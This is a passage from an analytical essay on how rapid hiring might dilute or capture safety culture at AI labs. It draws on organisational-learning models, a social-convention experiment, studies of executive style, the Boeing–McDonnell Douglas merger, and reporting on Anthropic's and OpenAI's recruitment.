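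For the last step, March set the chance that the code's view stays the same at (1 − *p*) to the power *k*, where *p* is the code's learning rate and *k* is the number of better-informed employees who disagree with the code minus the number who don't. If *p* is 0.5 and four of the five better-informed employees disagree with the code, *k* is 3 and the chance is 12.5%, whatever the other 45 employees think.

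Nobody in the model observes reality directly, and employees influence one another only through the code. Over time, the employees' beliefs become identical to those in the code, including the mistaken ones.

March ran each version of the model 80 times and found that organisations ended up with the most knowledge when employees adopted the code's beliefs slowly and the code was updated quickly from theirs. The code was usually more accurate than the average employee, so employees who adopted its beliefs quickly became better informed. But they also gave up the unusual beliefs that could have corrected the code. A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform staff with the same average rate, mostly because of what the slow learners contributed, although the fast learners got most of the benefit.

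March then let some employees leave in each period and replaced them with newcomers who had random beliefs. When socialisation was slow, this turnover made the code less accurate after 20 periods. When socialisation was fast, moderate turnover made the code more accurate, even though the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. The newcomers helped because they were occasionally right where the code was wrong, while the code already contained most of what long-serving employees knew.

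Turnover mattered even more when reality kept changing. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping each period. Without turnover, the code improved at first, then decayed until it was no better than guesswork, because everyone had come to agree and nobody was left to correct it. With a tenth of the staff replaced each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the model, also found that a little turnover helps and offsets some of the damage from fast socialisation.

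These results give a lab a reason to hire people who disagree with it and to let them keep disagreeing for a while. Schneider's model predicts that the lab will instead choose recruits who already share its beliefs, which would reduce the benefit. AI also changes quickly, so a lab whose staff all think alike may keep following safety rules designed for weaker models.

### What a lab counts as success

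In March's model, an organisation learns from the people who are most often right. A real lab has no list of correct answers, so it has to judge its staff by results it can measure. March did not write about AI labs, but his model suggests that a lab that measures success by capability will learn from its builders.

Suppose a lab has ten settled beliefs. Nine are about how to train a powerful model, and the tenth is that testing one takes twelve weeks. The lab is right about five of the nine. It hires builders who are right about seven, and its models improve, so its managers start to copy the builders. Most of the builders also think that two weeks of testing is enough. Their success at training doesn't show that they are right about testing, but everyone now listens to them, so the lab adopts their views on both, and its cautious employees then learn the two-week rule from the lab.

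This would be capture, and it would not take many people. In the dilution example, the cautious staff lost their majority only after the lab had hired thousands, but in March's model, four people who outperform the code can change it against the wishes of everyone else. The builders would have the most influence if they were successful and slow to adopt the lab's beliefs, as a founder who arrives with his old team is likely to be.

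A lab could avoid this by also counting safety work as success, for example by promoting an engineer who found a dangerous flaw the week before a launch. But good safety work is harder to recognise. March argued that organisations learn fastest from activities whose results are quick, certain and close at hand. He was explaining why companies refine old methods when they should explore new ones, and he counted risk taking as exploration, so his argument does not always favour cautious people. But launches show results sooner than safety tests do, which favours launches. If the lab skips a test and an accident follows, the people hurt may be outside the company, and the lab may learn little.

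A lab could also socialise its builders selectively. March used a single rate of socialisation for all 30 beliefs, but a lab can hold newcomers strictly to its release rules from the first day and leave them free to argue about training methods for years. It would then keep most of the benefit of hiring them. Their reputations might still give them influence in arguments about releases, and the model can't show whether a lab could prevent this, because it doesn't include reputations, salaries or bosses.

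The same paper contains a second model, which supports the view that competition matters more than hiring. March considered organisations that compete to come first, each with performance that varies around an average. Against one rival, only the average matters. As the number of rivals grows, variation matters more, because the winner is likely to be an organisation with an exceptionally good result. An organisation can then gain by accepting a lower average for a better chance of an exceptional result. A lab with several strong rivals therefore has a reason to hire bold people and back their riskier ideas, even if its existing staff are all cautious. Variation is a disadvantage for an organisation that mainly wants to avoid coming last.

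### When a culture survives growth

In their 1991 paper *Keeping the Faith*, J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll simulated companies whose managers have a fixed idea of the culture they want, which employees cannot change. Each employee has a score for how well they fit that culture. Recruits' starting scores depend on how carefully the company selects them. Managers and colleagues then influence those scores, and employees who fit badly are more likely to leave. In the simulations, which covered several types of organisation, the culture usually settled at a stable level, even in companies that were growing fast or losing many of their staff.

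A lab's culture can be stable without being strong. A simple calculation shows what its strength depends on. Suppose a lab persuades 25% of its unconvinced employees to put caution first each year, and nobody leaves. If *g* is the lab's yearly growth rate, *h* is the share of new hires who already put caution first, and *c* is that 25%, the cautious share of the staff eventually settles at (*c* + *gh*) ÷ (*c* + *g*).

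| Yearly growth | New hires who put caution first | Where the cautious share of all staff settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 40% | 83% |
| 100% | 40% | 52% |
| 100% | 80% | 84% |

A lab that grows by 10% a year can hire mostly incautious people and stay cautious, because it has time to persuade them. When a lab doubles every year, each year's newcomers equal the existing staff in number and there is too little time to persuade them, so it can stay cautious only by hiring people who are already cautious. Hiring risk-tolerant builders is therefore safer for a lab that is growing slowly, but labs want builders most when they are trying to grow fast.

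Carroll and Harrison later used their model to study mergers. LaPlante (2006), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the strongest influences were careful hiring, socialisation by managers, and the departure of employees who felt alienated. Carroll advised companies to treat the finding about alienation with caution because it "is based on specific assumptions in a theoretical model". In simulations of merged companies, the two cultures blended more slowly during growth and faster when the buyer was much larger than the company it bought. If that applies to AI, a lab of 5,000 people should find it easier to absorb a start-up of 30 than a rival half its own size.

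Harrison and Carroll's model depends on managers continuing to want the same culture. If a lab promotes its builders, they will decide whom it hires and what it teaches new staff. Hiring and training, which had preserved the lab's caution, would then preserve the builders' habits.

### How large a minority can overturn a convention

People often follow a rule because everyone around them does, and a committed minority may then be able to change it. Earlier estimates of how large that minority has to be ranged from 10% in some simulations of language to 30% or even 40% in studies of women in corporate leadership. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this by creating small societies online and trying to change their habits.

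Researchers randomly assigned 194 people to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing or how large it was. Even so, every group soon settled on one name that everybody used.

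The researchers then added people who were secretly working for them and who always used a different name from the one the group had agreed on. The ten groups formed five pairs, and in each pair this committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and a larger share of the other.

In the groups with the smaller minorities, an average of 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name by the last round. In all five groups with a minority of 25% to 31%, most of the ordinary members adopted it. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In one of the five pairs, the successful group had just one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

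Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which people remember their last dozen or so meetings and choose the name that would have earned them the most. Someone who keeps meeting the new name will eventually switch, making others more likely to meet it too. The model correctly predicted 80% of people's choices. In the model, the threshold is about 24% in a large population, and only slightly higher if people are somewhat attached to the old convention. The researchers stress that 25% is not universal, since the threshold depends on how much people remember and the rewards of the situation.

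A naming game lacks most of what makes a dispute about safety difficult. No name for a face is better than any other, so players only had to match their partners. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone make a weapon has a reason to keep testing it even if everyone else has stopped. The players also had equal power, whereas one vice-president at a lab can outweigh a hundred engineers. They could not talk to each other, hire people who agreed with them or resign. Few real employees are as stubborn as the confederates, whom the researchers had told never to switch names.

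The experiment is about a minority that wants one particular alternative and sticks to it. In the dilution example, 52% of the staff end up not putting caution first, which is far more than a quarter, but they need not agree on anything else. Some may want shorter tests, some may have no opinion, and some may just do what their manager asks. An acquired team with its own way of releasing products is closer to the minority in the experiment than thousands of unrelated recruits are. The team may be only a tiny part of the company, but it could still be more than a quarter of the department it joins.

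Some of a lab's habits do resemble the game. Teams that share a launch schedule have to agree on when the tests will finish, and a team that insists on twelve weeks disrupts the plans of everyone who expected six. People may adopt the shorter test because it makes working with their colleagues easier, whatever they think of the risk. But the same process could help the cautious side. If a quarter of a careless department refused to sign off launches without a full test, the others might start to plan for one.

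### Whether managers carry their policies with them

A senior hire with the authority to change company policies doesn't need a quarter of the company behind him. Companies often recruit leaders in the hope that they will repeat what they did elsewhere. When Starbucks hired Brian Niccol from Chipotle, it praised Chipotle's growth under him and how he had strengthened its culture, according to Columbia Business School.

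In *Managing with Style* (2003), Bertrand and Schoar tested whether managers take their policies from one company to the next. They used records from 1969 to 1999 to follow about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least three years at each of two or more large American companies. For each of the about 600 companies in the sample, they predicted its policies from its usual behaviour, the year, and circumstances such as size and cash flow. They then checked whether knowing who the managers were improved the prediction.

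Taking individual managers into account explained an average of more than four additional percentage points of the variation in company policies. The improvement was modest because a company's own history and circumstances already explained much of the variation, including 91% of it for capital spending. Managers mattered more for acquisitions, where they explained about 11 additional points. Companies in the sample made an average of 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile for effect on acquisitions reduced that number by about 0.5, and one at the 75th percentile raised it by about 0.4.

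Like chief executives, division heads and chief operating officers seemed to matter. They accounted for a large part of the effect on acquisitions. This is relevant to AI labs because a founder who sells their company to a lab is more likely to run one of its divisions than the whole lab.

Bertrand and Schoar also compared each manager's first company with the second. When the first company had borrowed more than expected, the second tended to as well, though the excess was about half as large. They found almost no sign of the manager's style at the second company in the three years before the manager arrived. This suggests that the managers caused the changes, although a board may also decide on a new policy and wait for the right person before starting.

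The study could not rule out that companies chose managers to suit changes they already wanted. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged that there is no "random allocation of top executives to firms" and did not try to estimate what the managers caused. A board that wants to buy more companies will look for someone who has bought companies before. The new manager's record then predicts the company's purchases, even if another manager would have made the same ones.

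Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, partly avoided this problem by studying chief executives who left for reasons unconnected with company policy. An earlier version, which they summarised in *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and used deaths, ill health and, for some tests, ordinary retirements. If chief executives impose their own styles, a company that unexpectedly has to replace one should often change course. The researchers found no unusual changes in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability.

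Fee and colleagues did find large changes after other departures, such as those where the board may have wanted someone new. The changes were larger when the company probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues think this means that individual managers make some difference, but that boards anticipate it and choose managers accordingly. They also concluded that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to another, which contradicts the earlier study.

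Part of the disagreement is about statistics. In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated the earlier analysis and generally found weaker effects. They then shuffled the data to assign managers to companies where they had never worked. The made-up careers produced results about as strong as the real ones, so the method can't be trusted to detect a manager's style. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) also followed managers between companies, and found that managers helped to explain how exposed each company was to movements in the whole market. This study deals more directly with risk, but the same concern applies to its findings about managers' effects, and it measures risk to investors rather than to the public.

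The later studies weaken the claim that a risk-tolerant executive brings his habits to each new company. They don't rule out another worry, that a lab's leaders may decide to release models faster and then hire or promote a builder because he is good at it. He would then be carrying out a change the leaders had chosen. To distinguish this from capture, an observer would need to know whether the lab had started to shorten its tests, or discussed doing so, before it chose him. None of these studies measured anything like a safety test, and a company could halve its testing without any visible change in its debts or investments.

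### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

Boeing's purchase of its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997 is probably the best-known story about newcomers ruining a careful company. Critics say that engineers ran Boeing until then, and that McDonnell Douglas's executives, who cared more about costs, took over after the purchase. They blame this change for the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

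People from McDonnell Douglas got powerful jobs at Boeing. Boeing's chief executive, Philip Condit, kept his post, but Harry Stonecipher, who had been chief executive of McDonnell Douglas, became president and chief operating officer of the combined company. John McDonnell, whose family had built up McDonnell Douglas, joined the board. Michael Sears, another McDonnell Douglas executive, became chief financial officer in 2000. When Condit resigned in 2003 during a scandal over military contracts, Stonecipher came out of retirement to replace him and stayed until March 2005. But Alan Mulally, a Boeing engineer, ran the airliner business for most of this time.

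Boeing changed a good deal in those years, paying more attention to costs and shareholders' returns. Its engineers went on strike for 40 days in 2000, and many of them complained that managers no longer respected their work. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, where it designed its airliners, to Chicago. For its next new airliner, the 787, it handed much more of the design and manufacturing to suppliers. Stonecipher told the *Chicago Tribune* in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture, so that Boeing would run "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". But Stonecipher may have exaggerated his own influence, and he was talking about business discipline, which need not make aircraft less safe.

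Official inquiries later found serious faults in Boeing's safety culture. In its September 2020 report on the 737 MAX, the US House of Representatives' transport committee found that pressure over costs and deadlines had affected the aircraft's development, and that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down after a false reading from one sensor. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did safety work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure.

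In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the FAA on Congress's orders reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Some employees doubted that they could raise concerns without retaliation. The two reports are strong evidence about Boeing from about 2011 onwards, but much weaker evidence about the merger, because neither inquiry was designed to establish whether people from McDonnell Douglas had caused the problems. There was also no comparable inquiry into the culture before 1997, so it is uncertain how much the culture changed.

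Competition is a strong rival explanation. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, agreed to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft in July 2011. Boeing had been considering a new design, but within weeks it committed to putting new engines on the 737, which was quicker and cheaper. Any management might have felt that pressure. But competition explains the choice of a modified 737 better than it explains why Boeing told pilots so little about the new software.

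Boeing's leaders also had their own reasons to care about costs. In the autumn of 1997, too soon for the newcomers to be responsible, the company's factories fell so far behind that it had to stop two production lines for several weeks. It made its first annual loss in 50 years. If Stonecipher had not been available, the board might have chosen a cost-cutter from somewhere else. This fits Fee and colleagues' finding that boards choose managers for the policies they want.

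Boeing's later leaders do not fit the simple story very well either. James McNerney, who led Boeing when it launched the 737 MAX, came from 3M and had spent most of his earlier career at General Electric. Dennis Muilenburg, who led it during the crashes, had worked at Boeing since the 1980s. Meanwhile, the FAA had given Boeing employees more responsibility for checking that the company's aircraft met the rules, so a weakness in Boeing's culture could do more damage than before.

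People who blame the merger can reply that a culture may outlast the people who created it. By the time Stonecipher left, Boeing had spent eight years promoting managers who met his standards, and those managers could go on promoting people like themselves. In March's model, likewise, once the code has adopted a belief, later recruits learn it from the code without having to meet the person it came from. The reply is plausible but hard to test, because almost anything that happened at Boeing after 1997 would be consistent with it.

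Comparing Boeing's divisions would give better evidence. If the newcomers caused the change, engineers should have lost arguments about safety first in the divisions that McDonnell Douglas executives ran, and later in the airliner business under Mulally. If the board or Airbus caused it, the airliner business should have changed at least as early. Boeing's design review records might show which happened, but the public evidence is mostly inquiries into one aircraft and the memories of people who already had a view of the merger.

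McDonnell Douglas was also far larger than any start-up an AI lab is likely to buy. It brought tens of thousands of employees to Boeing, and its chief executive took the second-highest post there the day the merger took effect. A founder who brings 30 engineers to a lab has no such position unless the lab's leaders grant it.

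## How Anthropic and OpenAI hired as they grew

Anthropic and OpenAI grew mainly by hiring individuals, and neither has absorbed a rival the size of McDonnell Douglas. Both hired so fast that newcomers soon outnumbered the people who had set the company's habits. Most of what outsiders know about how this affected the companies comes from journalists' anonymous sources, former employees' memories and remarks by chief executives.

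### From seven founders to more than 5,000 staff

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls about forty people in the San Francisco office on his first day in the autumn of 2022, about a year and a half after Anthropic was founded. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 by late that year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 employees over roughly the same months.

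Published figures for Anthropic's headcount in the autumn of 2026 disagree. Fortune alone gave three: 3,500 employees in mid-October (Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*), "more than 2,500" on 1 November (Fore, in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*) and 5,300 on 1 December (Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*). The lower figures are probably out of date, since Nolan reported more than 5,000 in November.

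If the figure of 5,300 employees is right, at least 94% of Anthropic's staff joined after late 2023, and headcount has grown about 2.6-fold each year since then. Suppose Anthropic persuaded a quarter of its unconvinced employees every year, and 40% of its recruits already put caution first. By the formula in the previous section, the cautious share of its staff would settle at 48%. To hold that share at 80%, 77% of recruits would have to be cautious when they joined. Nobody knows the real percentages, but when a lab grows this fast, its culture depends mostly on whom it hires.

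At first Anthropic hired people much like its founders, mostly from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the world's most neglected dangers. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. These sources are five anonymous people out of thousands, and former employees may be unhappier than those who stayed. Their account is equally consistent with dilution and capture.

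Anthropic's early staff did not all share the same motives either. Vendrov remembers a lunch at which someone said they were all there because they feared that AI might destroy humanity. A teammate disagreed, saying that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. Vendrov wrote this down four years later, gives only the gist of what people said, and warns that he was a junior employee describing a short period. If his memory is even roughly right, Anthropic already employed people who were there mainly to build when it was still small.

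Vendrov also found that Anthropic had largely settled its commercial plans before he arrived. It would sell dull services such as automated customer support, use the revenue to raise more money, and spend that money on training bigger models and doing more research. Vendrov doubted the plan but could not win the arguments about it, so he decided to set his doubts aside. Here the pressure to conform pushed a worried recruit towards accepting the company's pace.

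Most of the people Anthropic hires now are not famous builders. Fore reports that on 1 November it had more than 600 open jobs, including about 120 in sales, 50 in security and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Hiring so many salespeople could cost the company some of its founding culture even if it hires no reckless engineers, because a salesperson may have no opinion about how long to test a model but will know which customers are waiting for it.

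### The culture interview

Anthropic tries to keep its culture from being diluted mainly by requiring every candidate to take an interview about values. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces parts of a Washington Post investigation, which found that the company gave this "culture interview" even to people applying for back-office jobs. The Post relied on former employees and a May 2022 copy of Anthropic's careers page. One hiring manager described the interview to an applicant by text as a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

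In Anthropic's interviews, candidates describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remember a milder version about safety measures that might reduce revenue. A former employee said Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but does not fully script them, which may be why the memories differ.

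People also disagree about when the question about shares first appeared. Two former employees told Axios that it had not previously been part of the process, while people posting on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, date it to 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". All of them could be right if the interview is as old as the company and the question was added later. In that case, Anthropic added it at about the time its shares became a strong financial reason to apply.

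Dario Amodei seems to have had the same worry. In a podcast interview in February 2026, he said that Anthropic had done extremely well at making everyone believe their colleagues were there "for the right reason", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. By August, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. That report relies on one anonymous source, and Amodei may have had only a few people in mind. But he had little reason to invent doubts in private, so if the report is accurate, it is probably better evidence of his view than the interview, where he had good reason to praise his staff.

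When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial price, according to Fore. A typical recent recruit probably has far less, because the average includes an estimated 598 employees who were not founders and had stakes worth over $100 million. But even a fraction of $40 million could attract someone who has never thought about AI safety.

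Recruits also gain a small formal say in how Anthropic runs. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic said it would issue employees other than the co-founders a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters. The interview therefore also helps determine who gets these votes.

### An answer that candidates can learn

The question about worthless shares is a weaker filter now that newspapers have printed it, because candidates can work out what Anthropic hopes to hear. Fore notes that some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Much of that probably goes on technical practice, but applicants who spend that much are unlikely to neglect such a well-known question.

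In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, only 50 would really accept losing their shares for the sake of safety. If everyone answers honestly when asked, the lab can hire those 50. If 40 of the others have learned the right answer, 90 people pass and only 56% of them mean it, barely better than the 50% the lab would get by choosing at random.

The question may even put honest candidates at a disadvantage. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the shares fell to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Most people would be unhappy to lose a fortune. A lab that rejects those who admit this and hires those who deny it will end up with more employees who tell their managers what they want to hear. Those employees are the wrong people to run safety tests, which need someone willing to report unwelcome results.

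The question also tests for the wrong kind of risk. A founder who is already rich could sincerely say that he does not care about the share price because he wants to build the most powerful model in the world. He would pass, although a cautious lab has to worry about that eagerness to build. The question is better at identifying people who came for the money. They may well press for early launches, but people who would do the work unpaid may do the same.

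A lab learns more about candidates from evidence that is hard to fake. When Vendrov was considering Anthropic's offer, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. People who care mainly about money should be less willing to make such a pledge than to give a good interview answer. But Vendrov said yes without being sure whether the job depended on it. A generous person can also be careless with a dangerous model, so a lab could ask former colleagues whether the candidate had ever delayed a launch, and what was lost as a result.

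Anthropic does not negotiate over pay, a source told Axios. An ordinary recruit therefore cannot use competing offers to raise their pay, although a famous one may still be able to negotiate over what they will work on and with whom.

Amodei thinks Anthropic's reputation influences who joins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they rejected. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have mentioned it. If so, Anthropic's hiring makes its rivals more careful, a benefit that the dilution calculation leaves out. But people who have just accepted a job have good reason to give the chief executive a flattering explanation. The rivals' records of why candidates turned them down would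 be better evidence, especially if they showed how often candidates mentioned safety and how often they mentioned pay.

### What newcomers learn at Anthropic

Amodei also works on the culture himself, and told the podcast that he spends a third of his time on it, perhaps 40%. Every two weeks he talks to the staff for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics, and he answers questions in writing during the week. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a large part of the company attends. In Van Maanen and Schein's theory, this is a collective tactic, because newcomers hear the same message together, here from the person with the most authority to give it.

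A builder might learn several things from these talks. The Washington Post, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that staff treat certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass people and that the United States must limit China's AI development. A former employee who left in 2026 described a widespread attitude that gaining great power is responsible as long as Anthropic is the one gaining it. None of this would slow down a risk-tolerant builder, who could adopt the culture completely and have a better reason to hurry than when he arrived.

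Other parts of the message would restrain him. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. A newcomer's job probably determines which lesson he remembers. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities takes Amodei's statement as a promise to back her if she asks for more time, whereas someone who trains the models may think mainly about China.

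### Karpathy and Nordeen

Two of Anthropic's best-known recruits of 2026 joined in May, both to help the company work faster. Andrej Karpathy joined the department that handles pretraining, the first stage of training, which gives Claude its core knowledge and abilities. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* reports that he would help launch a team using Claude to speed up pretraining research. If the team succeeds, it will be a practical demonstration of recursive self-improvement, as The Next Web's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic to supercharge Claude’s pre-training with AI* points out. Karpathy works under Nick Joseph, who had argued two years earlier that a lab's safety policy needs a culture in which everyone believes in it.

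His assignment is in some tension with Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). In it, the company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also warned that using advanced AI to do AI research could make transformative systems arrive especially quickly, and said it might prefer a change of this size to take centuries. It said these concerns would shape its decisions, including those about hiring.

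The 2023 statement described capabilities research as one of three kinds of work the company did, and its rule only covered publishing that research. Karpathy's team can follow the rule by keeping its methods secret. But the team fits less well with the reason for the rule. Anthropic once kept its results private to avoid speeding up AI, and it now has a team whose purpose is to speed up its own AI research. Rivals who see a stronger Claude will try to match it whether or not they know how Anthropic built it.

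The evidence of an earlier promise to hold back is weaker, because it rests on one person's memory of what another said. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front on capabilities but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating the race. Amodei, who now defends being at the frontier, admits in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

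The order of events suggests that Karpathy didn't bring this change about. Anthropic already wanted to automate its research and hired someone very good to help. Harsh Mehta had started and led a project to automate AI research there before he left in December 2025, five months before Karpathy arrived. In February, the company had dropped its pledge to pause. The announcement of Karpathy's job also included his assignment, so he cannot have talked his new colleagues into it after he arrived.

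If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, competition explains that decision better than any recruit does. Nathan Calvin also complained that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. In Mowshowitz's summary of the reply, Amodei regarded this and the spending on AI research as ordinary business that predated his call for the industry to slow down.

Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, four months after Karpathy joined. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. In November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive would be unlikely to ask for such limits if eager builders had captured its leadership. Mowshowitz is less impressed because he reads the prospectus as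 saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. An essay asking everyone to slow down requires little of a company until someone agrees to it, though Anthropic has since given something up by pausing new model releases.

Karpathy could still have made a difference to a plan that others had chosen. Anthropic may have created the new team because he was available, and a researcher this famous attracts other researchers and can probably get more computing power. Internal plans would show whether the company had approved the team and set aside chips for it before talks with him began. It would also help to know whether the team's share of computing power has grown faster than the safety researchers' share.

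The case for hiring Karpathy to prevent harm is weak, because he was not running a dangerous project. After leaving OpenAI for the second time, in 2024, he founded Eureka Labs, which applies AI to education, and The Next Web reports that he paused its work to join Anthropic. If he would otherwise have kept teaching, the hire added one of the world's best-known researchers to the race without taking him from a careless company. The case is stronger if another lab would soon have recruited him. That is quite possible, since he said he was excited to get back to research and thought the next few years at the frontier would be especially formative. He sounds like one of the people Karnofsky had in mind, who will go wherever the frontier is.

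Ross Nordeen joined Anthropic from xAI, a direct competitor that he had helped found in 2023 after building supercomputing capacity at Tesla. He said he was joining to "focus on compute", Haranas reports. In the same message he praised his old team for bringing so much computing power into use so quickly, and said that he and the people he had met at Anthropic had a similar vision. His pride in building data centres quickly is not evidence that he would rush safety tests.

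As with Karpathy, Anthropic had decided what it wanted to do before it needed Nordeen. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Anthropic needs people who can carry out plans of that size. Nordeen may bring the next model forward by months just by doing his job well. If that leaves safety researchers less time to prepare for the model, the effect will have occurred without anyone weakening a rule, and an observer who looks only for arguments over launches will miss it.

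His departure may also have slowed xAI a little, which would count in favour of the hire if xAI is the less careful company. But a company of that size can usually replace one person.

### OpenAI's tribes and its recruits from Meta

OpenAI had rival camps long before most of its present staff arrived. In 2019, when the company had only a hundred or so employees, Sam Altman called the camps "tribes" in an email to staff, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023. Hao's later book, *Empire of AI*, describes three groups: one devoted to exploratory research, one to safety and one to running OpenAI like a start-up.

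OpenAI had people who wanted to move fast from early on, and the chief executive thought their division from more cautious colleagues serious enough to email all staff about it. This is evidence against the idea that outsiders changed a united, cautious lab. Later hiring could still have decided which group prevailed, and so could departures, since some of the most safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic within two years of the email. OpenAI became more commercial after 2019, but that alone doesn't show whether the start-up group recruited more allies or lost its opponents.

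The fastest growth came after ChatGPT. Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the data company Segment, joined OpenAI in May 2024, when it had a little over 1,000 employees. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, published in July 2025 shortly after he left, he wrote that it had passed 3,000 within a year. By then he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. New employees would usually have had to learn how OpenAI did things from people who had arrived only months earlier.

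French-Owen described OpenAI as having a strong bias towards action, where good ideas could come from anyone and several teams might build similar things before anyone coordinated them. He helped launch Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which his team took from the first lines of code to a public release in seven weeks. A founder before he joined the lab, he praised its speed rather than any restraint it may have placed on him.

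He also thought outsiders underestimated OpenAI's work on safety. He saw many people working on it, but mostly on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm, biological weapons and attacks that trick a model into disobeying its instructions. He saw less attention to the possibility that AI might seek power or improve itself out of control. The distinction matters because a lab that hires thousands of people from consumer technology companies may maintain or even increase its work on harms already familiar at those companies, while only a minority of its staff focus on the fears that led its founders to start it.

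French-Owen is a fairly good witness. He had left OpenAI, said he did not leave over a personal quarrel, and both praised and criticised the company. But he spent about a year there, mostly building one product, so he could not compare it with the OpenAI of 2019 or say what the research teams were like.

The Information reported in late 2025 that about one in five OpenAI employees had previously worked at Meta. Some staff worried that OpenAI was becoming too much like Meta, with more emphasis on growth and on how often people used its products. French-Owen had also noticed people moving from Meta to OpenAI, but he was more positive about it. He thought OpenAI resembled Meta in its early days, with a hugely popular consumer product and a desire to move quickly, and he rated the engineers who had come from Meta highly.

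A fifth of the staff is close to the quarter that overturned conventions in Centola and colleagues' naming game. But former Meta employees may not all want the same thing, and some may have left because they disliked how Meta treated its users. Their seniority matters more than their number. In 2025 OpenAI put Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app, in charge of its applications business. She could change how OpenAI develops its products even if no other former Meta employee worked there.

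Yet OpenAI had a reason to become more like Meta before it hired anyone from there. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, most of whom paid nothing, and OpenAI would naturally recruit from the few companies that had run anything that large. A test of whether the recruits then changed the company would compare teams working on similar products, some with many former Meta employees and some with few. If the teams with many started to judge their work by how often people came back to the app, and the others did so only later or not at all, that would support the staff who worried.

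### What a staff survey would have to ask

The most useful evidence would be an annual survey of a lab's employees, with the same questions about risk each year and the answers grouped by when people joined. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published one.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees in August 2026 and put mostly the same questions to nearly 11,000 American adults. The employees came from every department, and the researchers did not weight their answers to match the workforce, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Figures for Anthropic's headcount that month differ, so the share of the company that replied could be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

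The main findings cover the employees as a single group and don't compare people who joined in 2021 with people who joined in 2026. That comparison would not have settled much, because the questions were about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect work. More than half of the employees expected AI to be capable of at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. Someone who expects this might want to slow down because the change frightens them, or to speed up because they want Anthropic to get there first. Sacher and colleagues had no need to find out which, because they were studying disagreements about the economy.

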